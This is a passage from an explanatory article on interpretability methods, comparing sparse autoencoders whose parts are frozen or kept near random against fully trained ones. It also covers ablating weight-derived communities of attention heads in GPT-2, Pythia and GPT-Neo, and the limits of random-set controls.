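| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
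| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The version that matches the trained SAE on editing is also the least random. Its latents start in random directions, and training can move them as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. A latent at that limit can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training can align each latent with a real feature about 29 times more closely than chance would. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum from 0.8 to 0.95, which kept the latents closer to their random starts, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681.

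Interpretability and sparse-probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder still lets the encoder train, so freezing the encoder is the more relevant comparison for both. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability. The sparse-probing score was 0.638, still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, perhaps because some of the 74,000 random latents will correlate with whatever concept is tested, in almost every case.

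Across three layers in two models, fully trained SAEs scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each version had only three runs, so the comparisons without a significant difference are weak evidence that the versions perform equally well. The editing test can also show only small differences at some layers. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, since it preserves every other fact but never changes the intended one. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE with an explained variance of zero scored 0.485, while the fully trained SAE scored 0.527.

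Korznikov and colleagues have better evidence against relying on reconstruction, from an experiment with an answer key. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four types of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

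A measure can pass one kind of random comparison and fail another. Explained variance was higher for the fully trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) than for restricted versions in all 30 comparisons, but it often did not distinguish trained models from random ones. Sparse probing clearly distinguished trained models from random ones, but it distinguished fully trained SAEs from restricted versions less reliably.

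### Removing a community of heads

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used random sets of heads to test a group found from the weights alone. If the matrix $W$ determines what one component writes to the residual stream and $R$ determines what a later one reads, their coupling is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert\,\lVert W \rVert}$$

When each component uses a single direction, the coupling between two components is the absolute cosine similarity between their directions. In GPT-2 Small, about 89% of the couplings between heads were at least two standard deviations above or below chance, compared with about 4% in a randomly initialized model. Training therefore produces the couplings, but this comparison doesn't show what they do.

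Wang kept the 1,051 strongest connections between heads, and a clustering algorithm divided the connected heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five heads that Wang had identified by their behaviour as induction heads. To test the community's function, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The intact model's loss fell from 12.61 nats on the first 128 tokens to 0.21 on the copy, a copying gain of 12.40 nats. Wang then mean-ablated the community, parts of it, and, for each of these groups, five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

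| Heads removed | Number | Copying gain lost | Random sets, median | Random sets, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Community without the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| The other 24 heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |

The difference between 94.7% and 4.9% is too large to dismiss as an unlucky choice of random sets, although with only five sets the p-value can't fall below 1/6. Wang concludes that the community contains redundant copying mechanisms that tests of single heads don't detect.

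The last three rows partly support this. Head 4.11 attends to the previous token, which gives induction heads the information they need to find an earlier match. Removing it alone did almost nothing, and removing the other 24 heads reduced performance by 13.5%, but removing all 25 reduced it by 72.9%. Head 4.11 and some of the others therefore seem able to substitute for each other, like the hypothetical heads A and B. However, removing only the 24 heads did less damage than removing one of the random sets. That random set may have included some of the induction heads, since none of them are among the 24.

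The experiment is weaker evidence that the community's boundary is right. The 30 heads include six that researchers would already expect to matter for copying, while a random set usually includes few or none of them. A stricter control would remove those six and 24 random heads from the same layers. If this also destroyed about 95% of the gain, the other 24 members would be no more important than random heads.

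### When random sets are a poor control

Wang repeated the test on five other models. The last two columns give the median for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer and for sets of the same size drawn only from outside the community. A loss above 100% means the copy became harder to predict than the first block.

| Model | Heads in community | Loss, community | Loss, five induction heads | Loss, same layers | Loss, outside community |
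|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 47 | 93.4% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 184 | 108.5% | 3.6% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 | 86.2% | 60.0% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 97.1% | 41.3% | 90.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 101.3% | 63.7% | 97.1% | 63.5% |

The clearest result comes from GPT-2 Medium, where removing the community except for its five induction heads still eliminated 75.4% of the gain. But Wang counted only the top five induction heads in every model, and GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so the rest of the community may include lower-ranked induction heads.

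In Pythia-160M, removing random sets matched to the community by layer did four times as much damage as removing sets matched only by size. In Pythia-2.8B, proper matching is impossible because the community contains more than half of the heads in 17 layers. The layer-matched sets shared 222 of their 443 heads with the community, so the 90.5% loss from removing them is not evidence against the community's importance. In GPT-Neo-125M, removing random heads destroyed most of the copying even when none of them belonged to the community, and Wang doesn't count that model as evidence.

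Random directions can be too weak a control, as may have happened with the joint terms. In another experiment, Wang used the weights to choose two directions in the residual stream and deleted them, which destroyed 82–96% of the copying gain in six models. Deleting random pairs of directions destroyed at most 3%. But deleting the two directions along which activations vary most, which were chosen without regard to copying, destroyed 42–89%. They are therefore a more informative control than random directions.
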